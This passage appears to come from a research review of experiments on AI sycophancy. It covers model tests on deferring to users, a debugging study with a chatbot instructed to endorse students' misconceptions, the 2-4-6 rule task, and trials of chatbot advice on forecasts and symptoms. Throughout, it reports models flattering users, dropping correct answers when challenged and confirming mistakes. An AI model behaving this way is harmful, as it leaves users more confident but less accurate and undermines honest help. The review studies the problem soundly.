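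Reasoning does not always help, though. More reasoning made little difference to how much misleading input swayed the Claude models, and it gave no clear advantage against the false hints in the probability test.

### 102 models and the arguments they choose

Conlon and Schwardmann tested how models choose their arguments, using the 60 opening messages from their human experiment. Each of 30 decisions had two messages, which leaned in opposite directions. They sent all 60 to 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, which were among the leading models in September 2026. Another AI model counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each reply.

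A model that ignored the user's leaning would give the same arguments whichever way the user leaned, so on average half of them would support the user. All 102 models gave more supporting than opposing arguments. The share of supporting arguments has shown no significant trend since 2024 (an estimated fall of 0.24 percentage points a year, p = 0.77).

Two details make the flat trend a little less certain. In 27% of the replies the rater found no arguments on either side, and Conlon and Schwardmann entered these as 50%, which pulls every model's score toward the middle. They also had to change raters for models added after April 2026, because Anthropic retired the model they had been using. If the new rater is more lenient, it could hide a recent increase.

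The larger limitation for people who start out wrong is that the comparison counts supporting arguments, which aren't necessarily errors. It would record a reply as sycophantic if it gave two reasons to expect a high tax bill and then correctly calculated $10,500, even though the worker would still get the correction. So the steady level since 2024 doesn't show whether newer models endorse more or fewer outright mistakes.

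### When moving toward the user is reasonable

An assistant should change its answer when the user gives it new information that warrants the change. If the worker mentions having moved to a state with no income tax, the bill really is $8,000, and the assistant should say so. To exclude such cases, *Pander Score* (2026) uses questions on which a user is unlikely to know anything the model doesn't, and filters out prompts that introduce new evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) instead measures both how often models abandon a correct answer when asked "Are you sure?" and how often they correct a wrong one when given a note containing real evidence.

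Even an opinion given without reasons is some evidence if the person holding it is right more often than chance. Arvin reports one question on which GPT-4.1-nano, without a hint, assigned a probability of 63.7% to B, the right answer, 20.7% to C and 14.2% to D. When the student asked whether the answer was C, the probability of C rose to 98.9%.

If those probabilities are treated as the model's beliefs, Bayes' rule shows how far they should have moved. Suppose such students pick the right option 40% of the time and otherwise choose evenly among the three wrong ones. A student is then twice as likely to say C if C is right (40%) as if another option is right (20%). Doubling the weight on C raises its probability to about 35%, and B stays ahead at 53%. If students are right 60% of the time, they are 4.5 times as likely to say C when it is right, and C overtakes B with about 54%. The switch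 to C might therefore have been reasonable, but 98.9% confidence in it was not, because that would take a student more than 300 times as likely to say C when it was right as when it was wrong.

The test prompts rarely include information about how reliable the user is, so a model that changes its answer on a question it barely knew may not have reasoned badly, even though the test counts a mistake. Changing an answer it was nearly sure of is harder to justify, as is a change that depends on where a fact appears. In Christophe and colleagues' test, most of the damage from the "medical expert" disappeared when the claim of expertise moved from the user's message to the system instructions, although the claim was the same evidence in both places.

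In their October 2026 paper, Shapira and colleagues argue that sycophancy on factual questions is mainly a failure in how models weigh claims from different sources. They took questions that four models (Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, and the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6) had answered correctly, and attributed the same wrong answer to different sources. The models followed professors, textbooks and lookup tools far more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, the models sided with the source.

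Another experiment tested whether the models were trying to please the user. Models were told either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both conditions, which is some evidence against the view that models know better and are just being polite. But the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from another person, so evidence alone doesn't explain users' influence. Training on human approval could still have taught the models to overweight users' claims, even if they now do so whether or not the user will see the answer.

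The practical difficulty is that models that defer more to users are also more open to evidence. On a mix of right and wrong suggestions, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a trustworthy source's answer 27% of the time. Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time and the source's 98% of the time. A mistaken user can sway Sonnet 5 much more easily, but Opus 5 rejects most good corrections.

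Accepting corrections and being sycophantic seem to be linked in models' weights as well as in their behavior. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues zeroed 1,000 weights that they had selected using only examples of sycophancy. The models became less sycophantic but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, while their general abilities hardly changed.

### From a model's answer to a person's decision

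Nobody makes a decision in any of these tests. Even the 28 clinicians in Lopez and colleagues' data wrote their diagnoses for the earlier study and never saw GPT-4o's responses to them in this test.

As a rough calculation, suppose students who start out wrong accept 70% of the corrections they receive, as in the formal example. If they ask GPT-4.1-nano a neutral question, 68% receive the right answer and about 48% end up with it. If they state their mistake, 53% receive the right answer and about 37% end up with it. The model's accuracy falls by 15 points and the students' by about 10, but the students still do better than the 20% who would have corrected themselves alone in that example. The real figures would probably be lower in both cases, because questions that people get wrong tend to be harder for models too.

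Researchers also choose the user's mistakes and wording in these tests. Shapira and colleagues used the wrong option that another model ranked as most plausible, while Christophe and colleagues used every wrong option, including ones that few people would believe. Real users make some errors much more often than others, and many never state them. Several tests also require the model to reply with a single letter. Real replies usually include an explanation, which might expose the error to a careful reader or make the agreement more convincing. In the formal models, whether sycophantic advice was worse than no advice depended on whether people were assumed to stop checking after receiving it. Only experiments with people can test that assumption.

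## Experiments that make the assistant more or less agreeable

Researchers can test how sycophancy affects people's decisions by giving them the same problem with assistants that differ in how readily they agree, then scoring the results. Bo and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment of this kind. They had 24 undergraduates repair two faulty machine-learning programs, one with a chatbot that endorsed their mistaken ideas about the faults and one with a chatbot that corrected them.

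The students knew the basics of machine learning, but on average they got only about three of five screening questions right. One program used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to pick out people with high incomes. The other used logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs, to pick out good wines. The researchers planted four faults in each. In the income data, for example, low earners outnumbered high earners ten to one, and the program did nothing to compensate. In the wine data, one input was about a million times larger than another, which logistic regression handles badly unless the inputs are rescaled.

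Before they could use the chatbot, the students studied the program and wrote down what they thought was wrong with it. They then had 10 to 15 minutes to improve the program. The researchers encouraged them to start from their written hypotheses, so most conversations began, like the tax worker's, with a view that might be mistaken. Every student used both chatbots, one for each program, in a balanced order. Nobody told them that the chatbots differed.

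### How the two chatbots worked

For each reply, one model read the student's message and an answer key that gave the planted faults and some likely wrong guesses. It then listed what the student seemed to believe and misunderstand. A second model, GPT-4.1, received this list and the conversation, but not the answer key, and replied to the student.

The high-sycophancy chatbot had instructions to affirm the student's beliefs, to offer solutions that fit those beliefs even if they were wrong, and never to hint at a better idea. The low-sycophancy chatbot had no instructions about agreeing or disagreeing. When GPT-4.1 had a list of the student's misconceptions, it tended to correct them without being told to.

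To check that the chatbots differed as intended, Bo and colleagues sent both of them 80 questions that contained a misconception and 80 open questions that didn't. They then had GPT-4o compare the replies without labels showing which chatbot had written each one.

| Question and standard | High-sycophancy reply rated higher | Low-sycophancy reply rated higher |
|---|---|---|
| Misconception: more validating | 90% | 9% |
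| Misconception: more accurate | 23% | 68% |
| Open question: more validating | 55% | 43% |
| Open question: more accurate | 45% | 52.5% |

The differences on open questions were not statistically significant. But an outside expert who rated a sample of 15 open questions found the high-sycophancy chatbot more validating on 63% of them and the low-sycophancy chatbot more validating on 3%, so the two probably still differed somewhat on these questions. The two chatbots did about equally well on a general computer science exam (82% and 80% at college level), which suggests that the instructions hadn't made either one less capable.

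### One misconception in two chatbots

One student thought that the income program couldn't be overfitting, because it used only six features. A program overfits when it learns the quirks of its training data so closely that it does badly on anything new. This one was overfitting badly. The paper's sample of the students' screen gives the program an F1 score of 0.78 for high earners in the training data and 0.13 in new data. (F1 is high only if a program finds most of the people it is looking for and flags few others.)

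The paper also includes the first model's notes on a student with this belief. According to the notes, the student thought six features and more than 23,000 examples made overfitting unlikely, and blamed the poor results on unshuffled data. The student didn't realize that a random forest with very deep trees can still overfit.

The low-sycophancy chatbot told the student directly that the program was overfitting and suggested code changes. The student dismissed the correction, didn't change the code, and later rated the chatbot unreliable because it had insisted on a problem they still didn't believe existed.

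The high-sycophancy chatbot would have received the same notes, with instructions not to mention the misconception. It would presumably have agreed that six features were too few to cause overfitting and helped to shuffle the data. Shuffling would have fixed one of the four planted faults, but the program would still have overfitted, and the chatbot would have told the student that it didn't.

Another student did bring the high-sycophancy chatbot a misconception about the wine program. The chatbot endorsed it and supplied code for a problem the program didn't have. The code produced errors, and the student spent several more turns trying to get it to run. Afterward, the student said, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

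### What happened to the programs

Bo and colleagues scored each repaired program on data it had not seen, on a scale where 0% is the faulty program's F1 score and 100% is the score with all the researchers' fixes. Students' programs averaged 49.3% with the low-sycophancy chatbot and 4.8% with the high-sycophancy one (p = .003). The test statistic implies a 95% interval of roughly 17 to 72 percentage points for the difference, so there is good evidence that students did worse with the high-sycophancy chatbot, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

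The average improvement with the high-sycophancy chatbot was not significantly different from zero. The standard deviation was 63 points, so some students must have made their programs worse.

The researchers also classified what students did with the chatbot's advice in each session. Over-reliance, defined as making a mistaken change to the code on the chatbot's recommendation, made up 47.4% of interactions with the high-sycophancy chatbot and 3% with the low-sycophancy one, measured by share of working time. Students included misconceptions in their questions and followed the advice about equally often with both chatbots, so most of the difference in over-reliance came from the chatbots' replies.

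These figures depend on judgment more than the F1 scores do. One of the two people who classified the sessions had built the chatbots and run the experiment, and knew how each chatbot was supposed to behave.

### What happened to the students' beliefs

Before and after each chat, students rated 12 statements about the program, such as a claim that it suffered from overfitting, from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The researchers reversed the sign of the ratings for false statements, so that a positive rating always meant a correct belief. They then averaged the ratings to get a confidence-weighted score and, as a simpler measure, counted the correct beliefs.

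After adjustment for their earlier ratings and other differences, students' confidence-weighted scores were 21.6 points lower with the high-sycophancy chatbot (standard error 6.7). The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly. Scores can change without changing that number, because a student who goes from −60 to −10 on a statement is much less wrong but still doesn't count as right. Only the low-sycophancy chatbot significantly improved ratings that began on the wrong side of zero. Neither chatbot made much difference to beliefs that were already correct.

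The estimated loss was smaller among students who used chatbots heavily, though that estimate was only about twice its standard error. This is consistent with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that frequent AI users' choices converged more.

Most students did not notice the sycophancy. In interviews, 17 of the 24 described no difference between the chatbots related to sycophancy, and students' ratings of the chatbots' helpfulness and reliability did not differ significantly. Some blamed themselves, including one who thought they had done worse with the high-sycophancy chatbot because they had asked it irrelevant questions. Users who blame their own questions have little reason to doubt the chatbot's answers, so the problem is hard for them to fix.

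### How far the result carries

The low-sycophancy chatbot received a list of the user's mistakes from a model that had seen the correct answers, though it did not see those answers itself. An ordinary assistant often fails to detect that the user is wrong, and then it has no correction to withhold. The high-sycophancy chatbot was also unusual, because it had instructions never to correct anyone. The experiment therefore compares close to the most helpful disagreement with close to the most stubborn agreement, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate the effect.

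The advice to start from a hypothesis probably also increased the gap. In pilot sessions, some people just asked the chatbot what was wrong with the code, and the two chatbots behaved similarly because there was no belief to endorse. Real users often ask such questions, and when they do, they would get less sycophancy from the same assistant.

It is also unclear which part of the high-sycophancy chatbot's behavior caused the harm. Its instructions combined warm endorsement of the student's idea with code that implemented it. A chatbot that praised the idea but fixed the actual fault might have done no harm.

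### Guessing the rule behind 2-4-6

Batista and Griffiths separated praise from content in a much larger experiment, with 557 people. They tested their theoretical argument that evidence chosen to fit a user's guess makes the user more confident but no closer to the truth. The task was the 2-4-6 puzzle described earlier, in which someone might guess "increases by 2" when the rule is just three even numbers. They adapted it from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960.

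In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right, and received a new sequence of three numbers from an AI, GPT-5.1. They therefore saw only two new sequences before their final guess. Batista and Griffiths randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the AI.

| Version | How the AI behaved | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
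| Random sequence | Gave random even numbers from a prepared list, whatever the person had guessed | 29.5% |
| Rule disconfirming | Chose even numbers that broke the person's guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Praised the person's thinking, with no instructions about which numbers to choose | 11.8% |
| Rule confirming | Chose even numbers that fit the person's guess | 8.4% |
| Default | Ran the puzzle with no instructions about praise or which numbers to choose | 5.9% |

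People who got random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the default AI, a difference of 23.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13.2 to 34.0). More people failed to finish with random sequences, and 16% of that group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the rule-confirming group. If that 16% also gave no final guess and would all have failed to find the rule, the success rate for the whole group would be about 25%, still about four times the default rate.

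Confidence changed in the opposite direction. Between the first and last rounds, it rose by 9.5 points with the rule-confirming AI and 5.4 with the default AI, but fell by 20.6 with the disconfirming AI and 56.8 with random sequences. Most people in the random group still didn't find the rule, but on average they had become much less sure of their guesses. The experiment ended before anyone could check further, so it doesn't show whether the more confident people would have stopped checking sooner.

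People did about as badly with the default AI as with one told to confirm their guesses. Batista and Griffiths report that the discovery rates were statistically equivalent, but their test allowed a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points. Only 5.9% of people found the rule with the default AI, so the rate with the confirming AI could have been three times as high and still fallen within that limit. The similarity in confidence is more informative, because that test would have detected a difference of 11.3 points on a 100-point scale.

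### Agreement or uninformative examples

None of the AIs needed to say anything false, because 8-10-12 does fit the rule. But it is a weak example because it also fits almost every wrong guess. The table below compares it with the paper's example of a disconfirming sequence and an invented random one.

| Guess about the rule | 8-10-12 | 2-8-14 | 12-4-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increases by 2 | Fits | Ruled out | Ruled out |
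| Evenly spaced numbers | Fits | Fits | Ruled out |
| Even numbers in increasing order | Fits | Fits | Ruled out |
| Even numbers (the actual rule) | Fits | Fits | Fits |

How much an example rules out seems to matter more than whether it agrees with the user's guess. The disconfirming AI contradicted people's guesses every time, but it raised discovery to only 14.1%, which was not significantly better than the confirming AI's 8.4%. A person who learns that "increases by 2" is wrong can move to the next guess in the table, and two examples may not be enough to reach the bottom of it. Random numbers can eliminate several guesses at once.

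Praise doesn't seem to have been the cause either. People whose AI was told to make them feel intelligent did no worse than people with the default AI, and possibly a little better (11.8% versus 5.9%), but with about 100 people in each group, that is a difference of only about six people.

It is therefore uncertain whether the default AI was sycophantic here in the sense of adapting to the user. It might have followed 2-4-6 with 8-10-12 even if it had not been given the person's guess, because that is the natural continuation. Batista and Griffiths list a preference for consistent continuations among the possible causes. Asking the same AI for its next example without giving it the guess would settle the question.

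The result matters for people who start out wrong, whichever explanation is right. Someone who asks a chatbot for an example to test an idea will often get one that fits the idea, and will become more confident. Making the chatbot less flattering would not necessarily fix this, because it would also have to look for examples that could prove the user wrong in several ways.

### When there is little to correct

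Another experiment made a chatbot far more sycophantic and found no measurable effect on people's work. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits, a "baseline" version had no special instructions, and two sycophantic versions were told to validate users mildly or strongly. All four answered 53% to 54% of neutral exam questions correctly. Their results differed on another set of questions, where a simulated user kept challenging the model's answers.

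| Version | Right answers after repeated challenges | Average gain in email score |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 0.24 |

The last column comes from 198 people who wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about a noisy neighbor. They wrote a first draft alone, asked their version of the chatbot for feedback at least twice, and revised. Another AI model scored the drafts from 0 to 5. The emails improved by 0.3 points on average, and their final quality did not differ significantly between chatbot versions.

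One explanation is that this task involved few mistaken judgments. Most adults know how to complain about headphones, and feedback on wording can help even if it comes with too much praise. The versions also differed less in how they gave feedback than in how well they defended an answer. In a separate test of whether feedback became more positive when users said they liked a piece of work, it did so in 95% of comparisons for the baseline version, 90% for the strongly sycophantic version, and 65% for the objective version. A chatbot that gives up nearly every right answer under pressure may therefore review an email much as an ordinary chatbot does.

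Even here, the experiment doesn't rule out harm from sycophancy. The interval for the strongly sycophantic version runs from 0.11 points worse than baseline to 0.19 points better, and a loss of 0.11 would be more than a third of the average gain.

In a companion study, 200 people discussed policy questions with the same four versions and rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Their confidence in their opinions fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the baseline, though the evidence for this difference was weaker. Because the questions had no right answers, the study can't show whether those people were right to become less sure. The ratings do suggest that a company would lose some user approval if its assistant disagreed more. Bo and colleagues found little sign of this among their 24 students. Naveed and Fain's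 objective version may have been blunter, or a study of 24 people may have been too small to detect the effect.

### Estimates, forecasts, investments and medicine

Few experiments outside programming and puzzles vary how much the assistant agrees with users and score the result. For numerical estimates, forecasts and investments, Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment appears to be the only one with results. Its more sycophantic chatbot did not drive people with opposite leanings further apart, but it brought them together less than the ordinary chatbot did.

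No experiment on medical choices appears to have varied how willing the assistant is to agree. Neither the trials with planted errors nor Everett and colleagues' trial of AI as a first or second opinion did so. In the model tests described earlier, AI models differed widely in how easily a clinician's input could mislead them, so a trial could compare two existing models without needing a sycophantic prompt.

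Koyuturk and colleagues scored users' survival rankings, but they randomized the training that users received and did not vary the chatbot's agreeableness. People whose errors reappeared in the advice may have differed in other ways from people whose errors didn't, so the link between repeated errors and worse final rankings is only a correlation.

Two projects should eventually fill some of these gaps. Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026) registered a plan, *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, to recruit 800 people to answer 30 multiple-choice questions on English and mathematics or on facts about social groups. After each answer, participants see an AI's answer and rate it. When they are wrong, the AI agrees with them 45% of the time in one group and 25% in the other. The registration, last updated in May 2026, gives no results.

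The design is unusual because the AI's accuracy hardly changes. When users start out wrong, the AI gives the right answer 44% of the time in the more agreeable group and 47% in the other. The extra agreement mostly replaces wrong answers that differ from the user's. In the tax example, a worker who proposes $12,500 would hear $12,500 more often from the more agreeable AI and $8,000 less often, but would hear the correct answer, $10,500, about equally often from both. Because both groups receive nearly the same number of corrections, any effect would have to come mainly from the agreement itself.

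Participants predict how well they will do on ten final questions and then answer them. This could show whether frequent false confirmation makes people overconfident, which is the first step in the argument that it stops them from checking. The study can't measure how many errors the AI corrects, because participants don't revise their answers.

In the other project, Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are studying AI advice on economic decisions. According to LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*, an article from the university's Initiative on the Digital Economy, they distinguish numerical sycophancy, which moves an answer toward the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, which adds flattery or reassurance. Telling the tax worker $11,500 would be numerical sycophancy, while praising the worker's careful reasoning and then giving the correct total of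 $10,500 would be only verbal sycophancy.

The researchers plan to vary the AI's answers separately from user factors, such as starting confidence and awareness of sycophancy, and to measure the quality of the final decisions. That would help answer the question that Bo and colleagues' combined instructions left open. The article describes the experiment as in progress and reports no findings.

### How people would have done alone

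None of the completed experiments described in detail here had a group that worked without AI, so they can only compare assistants with each other. In the earlier worked example, users of an assistant that never accommodates end up 14 percentage points more accurate than users of one that accommodates 80% of the time. That gap would be the same whether unaided users reached 62% accuracy, worse than with either assistant, or 80%, better than with both.

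In the debugging experiment, the 4.8% improvement is measured against the faulty program that students received, not against what they would have achieved alone. The high-sycophancy chatbot did no harm if students would have improved their programs by 2% in 15 minutes without help, but it was worse than no chatbot if they would have managed 20%. The student who spent several turns trying to run irrelevant code suggests one way that could happen. When an assistant turns a wrong idea into code, the student may spend time on it that could have gone to finding the real fault.

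The rule-discovery experiment is just as hard to interpret on this point. People did best when given random examples, but that is a demanding standard because people don't usually test their own ideas at random. In Wason's original puzzle, participants proposed sequences and learned whether each one fit the rule, and most chose sequences that fit what they already believed. A group without AI might therefore have chosen 8-10-12 on their own and found the rule no more often than people who used the default chatbot.

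## Experiments that compare an ordinary assistant with no AI

Conlon and Schwardmann included the no-AI comparison that those experiments lack. In March 2026, they recruited 1,510 participants online to match US adults in gender, race and age. However, 59% of participants had a four-year degree, compared with 34% of US adults.

Each participant worked through 10 of 30 tasks in random order. For each task, they read the problem, answered two comprehension questions, and clicked one of two buttons to show which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide straight away or to chat first with either an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one. Everyone faced each condition three or four times. At the end, the researchers picked one task per person and carried out the decision, so most choices could affect somebody's pay.

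Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, chosen at random. The ordinary one had instructions to hold a friendly conversation and keep its replies short. The more sycophantic one had the same instructions, plus a sentence telling it to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Each chat lasted two and a half to four minutes and began with a prepared message that summarized the problem and stated the participant's leaning. Participants could edit this message but did so only 14% of the time, so the chatbot almost always received their leaning at the start.

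### A forecast, a tax bill and a portfolio

In the forecasting task, participants had to forecast a company's 2026 earnings, given that it earned $50,000 in 2024 and $75,000 in 2025. According to the instructions, the change in earnings is 20% of the company's previous change ($25,000) plus 80% of a market trend ($5,000). Earnings therefore rise by $5,000 plus $4,000, so the right forecast is $84,000. Someone who expects another $25,000 of growth would forecast $100,000. The leaning buttons were labeled "Higher forecast" and "Lower forecast", and a forecast within $3,000 of the right answer could earn a $3 bonus.

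The tax task is the $10,500 problem from the start of this report. Participants answered it on a slider from $0 to $40,000.

The portfolio task is the $1,000 split described earlier, between savings and a stock fund that had historically returned about 5% a year. If the researchers selected this task, they would pay a bonus a year later based on the fund's real return. One participant leaned toward savings. The ordinary chatbot said that this made sense and asked how they would feel if the fund fell by 15%. When the participant said it would bother them, the chatbot suggested an 80/20 split, and the participant put $200 in the fund. Another participant, who leaned toward the fund, got the more sycophantic chatbot. It praised their openness to risk but eventually suggested an even split, and the participant put $650 in the fund.

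### How far the chats moved people

To measure sycophancy, Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations that might come up across the 30 tasks and had another AI model record which ones the chatbot raised in each conversation. On average, 62% of the considerations raised by the ordinary chatbot supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one. Human raters who checked 160 of the conversations agreed with the model about 79% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with one another.

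The main outcome is whether choices converged or diverged. In an invented example, people who lean toward the stock fund invest $700 on average when they decide alone, and people who lean toward savings invest $400, a gap of $300. If a chat changes those averages to $670 and $430, the gap falls to $240, so choices have converged by $60. The researchers divided each task's results by the spread of choices in the no-AI group to average across dollars, hours and percentages.

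Without AI, the gap between the choices of people leaning up and those of people leaning down averaged 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot lowered the first group's choices by 0.11 and raised the second group's by 0.10, which narrowed the gap by about a fifth.

| Change relative to no AI, in standard deviations | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the choices of people who leaned opposite ways | −0.22 | −0.03 (not significant) |
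| Gap between their confidence in one direction over the other | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Average error on objective tasks | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Certainty about the final answer on objective tasks | +0.16 | +0.17 |
| Certainty about the final answer on other tasks | +0.13 | +0.20 |

The more sycophantic chatbot did not measurably make choices converge or diverge. The 95% interval for its effect on the gap runs from about −0.10 to +0.04, which is evidence against the runaway effect that people fear, at least over a three-minute chat.

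The more sycophantic chatbot did affect confidence. After each numerical decision, participants said how sure they were that the right answer lay on one side of a fixed threshold. The chatbot pushed these judgments further apart, so people became surer of the direction they had started in, even though their choices hadn't changed. On objective tasks, it also made people about as certain of their answers as the ordinary chatbot did, possibly with less reason. Its improvement in accuracy falls from 0.10 to 0.04 standard deviations after adjusting for differences between tasks and people, and is then no longer significant, while the ordinary chatbot's improvement stays at 0.12. The evidence for a difference in accuracy between the two chatbots is weak (p = 0.09 even after adjustment), but false confirmation would make people more certain without making them more accurate.

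### What the experts expected

Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, to predict the results. About 85% correctly expected the ordinary chatbot to be sycophantic. Assuming it was sycophantic, 82% expected it to make choices diverge, and only 10% predicted convergence at least as large as the actual result.

The researchers compared these survey predictions with an effect of 0.13 standard deviations, not the headline 0.22. Three of the 30 tasks offered only two choices, such as cooperating with a partner or not. Someone who was already going to cooperate can't cooperate more after a chat, so almost any influence on them, even confusion, counts as convergence. For these three tasks, the researchers replaced the choice with the participant's certainty about it. This change alone accounts for the lower figure, which is probably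 the fairer summary.

Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that the experts may also have expected more divergence because the survey asked about sycophancy just before asking about its effects. But nearly three-quarters of the experts who did predict convergence were wrong about the reason. They thought blatant agreement would make people reconsider. If so, the more sycophantic chatbot should have produced more convergence, but it produced less.

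### Checks on the result

The estimate points toward convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, so convergence did not depend on a few unusual ones. Only one task, naming a price for two bags of coffee, shows even marginal evidence of divergence (p = 0.054), and one such result among 30 could easily be chance.

The researchers tested several other explanations:

- The button labels on a carbon-offset task contradicted themselves. Leaving the task out makes the convergence slightly larger.
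- Participants might have found the ordinary chatbot critical only by contrast with the flattering one. Convergence would then have grown as people met both, but it was similar in the first five tasks (0.18) and the last five (0.24).
- The chatbots knew that they were talking to participants in a study. Without that sentence in its instructions, the ordinary chatbot's opening replies were about equally sycophantic, and the same was true without the request for short replies.
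- Choices converged with both GPT-4o (0.18) and GPT-5.2 (0.24).

Random answering is a harder explanation to rule out. If chatting only made people answer more randomly, those near the end of a scale would move toward the middle and the groups would appear to converge. But errors on the objective tasks fell, and more random answers would have increased them.

Participants also rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Before each task, they could say whether they wanted AI help. They wanted it most on objective and complex tasks. The ordinary chatbot made participants' choices converge about equally whether or not they had wanted help.

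### Whether people who began wrong got corrected

A chat can bring two groups' forecasts closer together while making one group less accurate. Suppose the right answer is $84,000, and people leaning toward a higher forecast say $100,000 on average while people leaning toward a lower one say $88,000. If a chat moves those averages to $97,000 and $91,000, the gap halves, but the lower group's average is now $7,000 too high instead of $4,000.

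A leaning is also not the same as an error. Workers with $10,500 and $12,500 in mind might both click "a larger share of earnings", and the chatbot can agree with both of them and still calculate $10,500. The experiment is therefore an easier test than the one in which a worker proposes $12,500 and asks whether it sounds right, because there the chatbot can agree only by endorsing a wrong number. Participants could type a figure later in the chat but did not have to.

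The fall in average error is better evidence, because it scores final answers against the truth. But an average can still improve while the people who began wrong get worse. In an invented example, half of the participants begin with the right tax bill and half with the wrong one:

| Average final error | No AI | With chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Began right | $600 | $200 |
| Began wrong | $2,000 | $2,200 |
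| Everyone | $1,300 | $1,200 |

Here the chatbot reassures both people who started out wrong and people who started out right but might otherwise have changed their answers. Overall accuracy improves, but the people who started out wrong would have done better without the chatbot.

Neither the paper nor its appendix reports results separately for participants whose leanings were right and those whose leanings were wrong. Some results suggest that the ordinary chatbot did correct mistakes. On objective tasks alone, choices converged by 0.18 standard deviations, so people moved away from their leanings as their errors shrank. If the chatbot had mainly strengthened people's existing beliefs, choices on those tasks should have diverged. This makes the hypothetical pattern above less likely but doesn't rule it out.

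Conlon and Schwardmann's data could probably settle the question for at least two tasks, because in those a participant's initial leaning is either right or wrong. In one, someone draws a red marble from a bag that is either mostly red (60% red) or mostly blue (40% red), and the mostly blue bag was twice as likely to be chosen. The chance that the marble came from the mostly red bag is (1 × 60%) ÷ (1 × 60% + 2 × 40%), or 43%, so anyone leaning toward "Probably the Red Bag" is wrong. In the other, participants divide $10 between milk at $0.50 a bottle and juice at $1, using a formula that rewards variety. The best split puts two-thirds of the money into milk, so "Spend more on juice" is wrong. Participants gave their leaning before the random assignment, so it would be fair to take those who leaned the wrong way and compare the errors of people who had a chat with the errors of people who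 didn't. The groups would be small, though, because each person saw only a third of the tasks.

People in the no-AI condition went straight from their leaning to their final decision, while chat users first spent about three minutes discussing the problem. Some of the improvement could come from the extra time. Conlon and Schwardmann found no link between chat length and convergence, but nearly all the chats were about equally long, so they could easily have missed one.

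Because there was no delay, participants also had little chance to do the kind of checking that a chatbot's agreement can prevent. In the formal examples, sycophantic advice was worse than no advice because it prevented that checking. Participants here had no evening to go back over the tax brackets and no colleague to ask, so the experiment measures what the chatbot adds during the conversation but would miss much of the checking that its agreement prevents afterward.

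### Why a sycophantic chatbot might still help

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chats worked mainly by giving people information. Even a chatbot that favors the user's side raises some points against it, states facts, and sometimes gives the right number. Users who are familiar with chatbots may also discount some of the chatbot's agreement, as Conlon and Schwardmann assume in their theoretical model.

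The conversations fit this account. Among people who used the ordinary chatbot, choices converged less when a larger share of its arguments supported the user. (The paper's text accidentally reverses this result, but its table is clear.) Choices converged more when the chatbot stated more checkable facts and, on objective tasks, when it mentioned a number close to the right answer. The substance of the arguments predicted convergence better than flattery or general agreement. Convergence was no greater when the chatbot asked more questions, although one might expect it to be if the chatbot worked by getting people to reflect.

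All of these links are correlations, because the user helps to determine what the chatbot says. In one transcript, a participant was deciding how many counting jobs to take at $0.25 each, and was leaning toward more. After working out that 20 jobs would pay only $5, the participant admitted that the work felt tedious. The chatbot agreed that this was important and suggested committing to fewer. The participant settled on 10. In the data, this looks like a chatbot raising opposing arguments and a user moving away from a leaning. But the participant was already having doubts, and the chatbot may simply have agreed with them, so sycophancy toward a user's second thoughts would also produce convergence.

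The researchers partly avoid this problem by looking only at the chatbot's reply to the prepared opening message, which the participant hadn't influenced. Across tasks and chatbots, choices converged less when that reply was more one-sided (p = 0.004). The comparison between the two randomly assigned chatbots also supports this. The evidence that one-sided advice weakens convergence is good, but there is much less evidence about which part of an ordinary chat causes this.

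The experiment also gives only limited support to the claim that market forces won't make things worse. Participants used the flattering chatbot three or four times in an hour, without knowing which one it was, so they had no chance to grow attached to it.

### Members of the public with symptoms

*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which people with AI did better than people alone in 85% of studies, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. That is several times the gain on Conlon and Schwardmann's objective tasks, though the tasks and scoring differ too much for a close comparison. Results are much less encouraging for people assessing their own symptoms.

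Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of common medical problems, written as though the participant were the patient. Participants had to choose among five responses, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

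Chatbot users did no better than the control group at choosing the right level of care, and did worse at naming a relevant condition. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the control group (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

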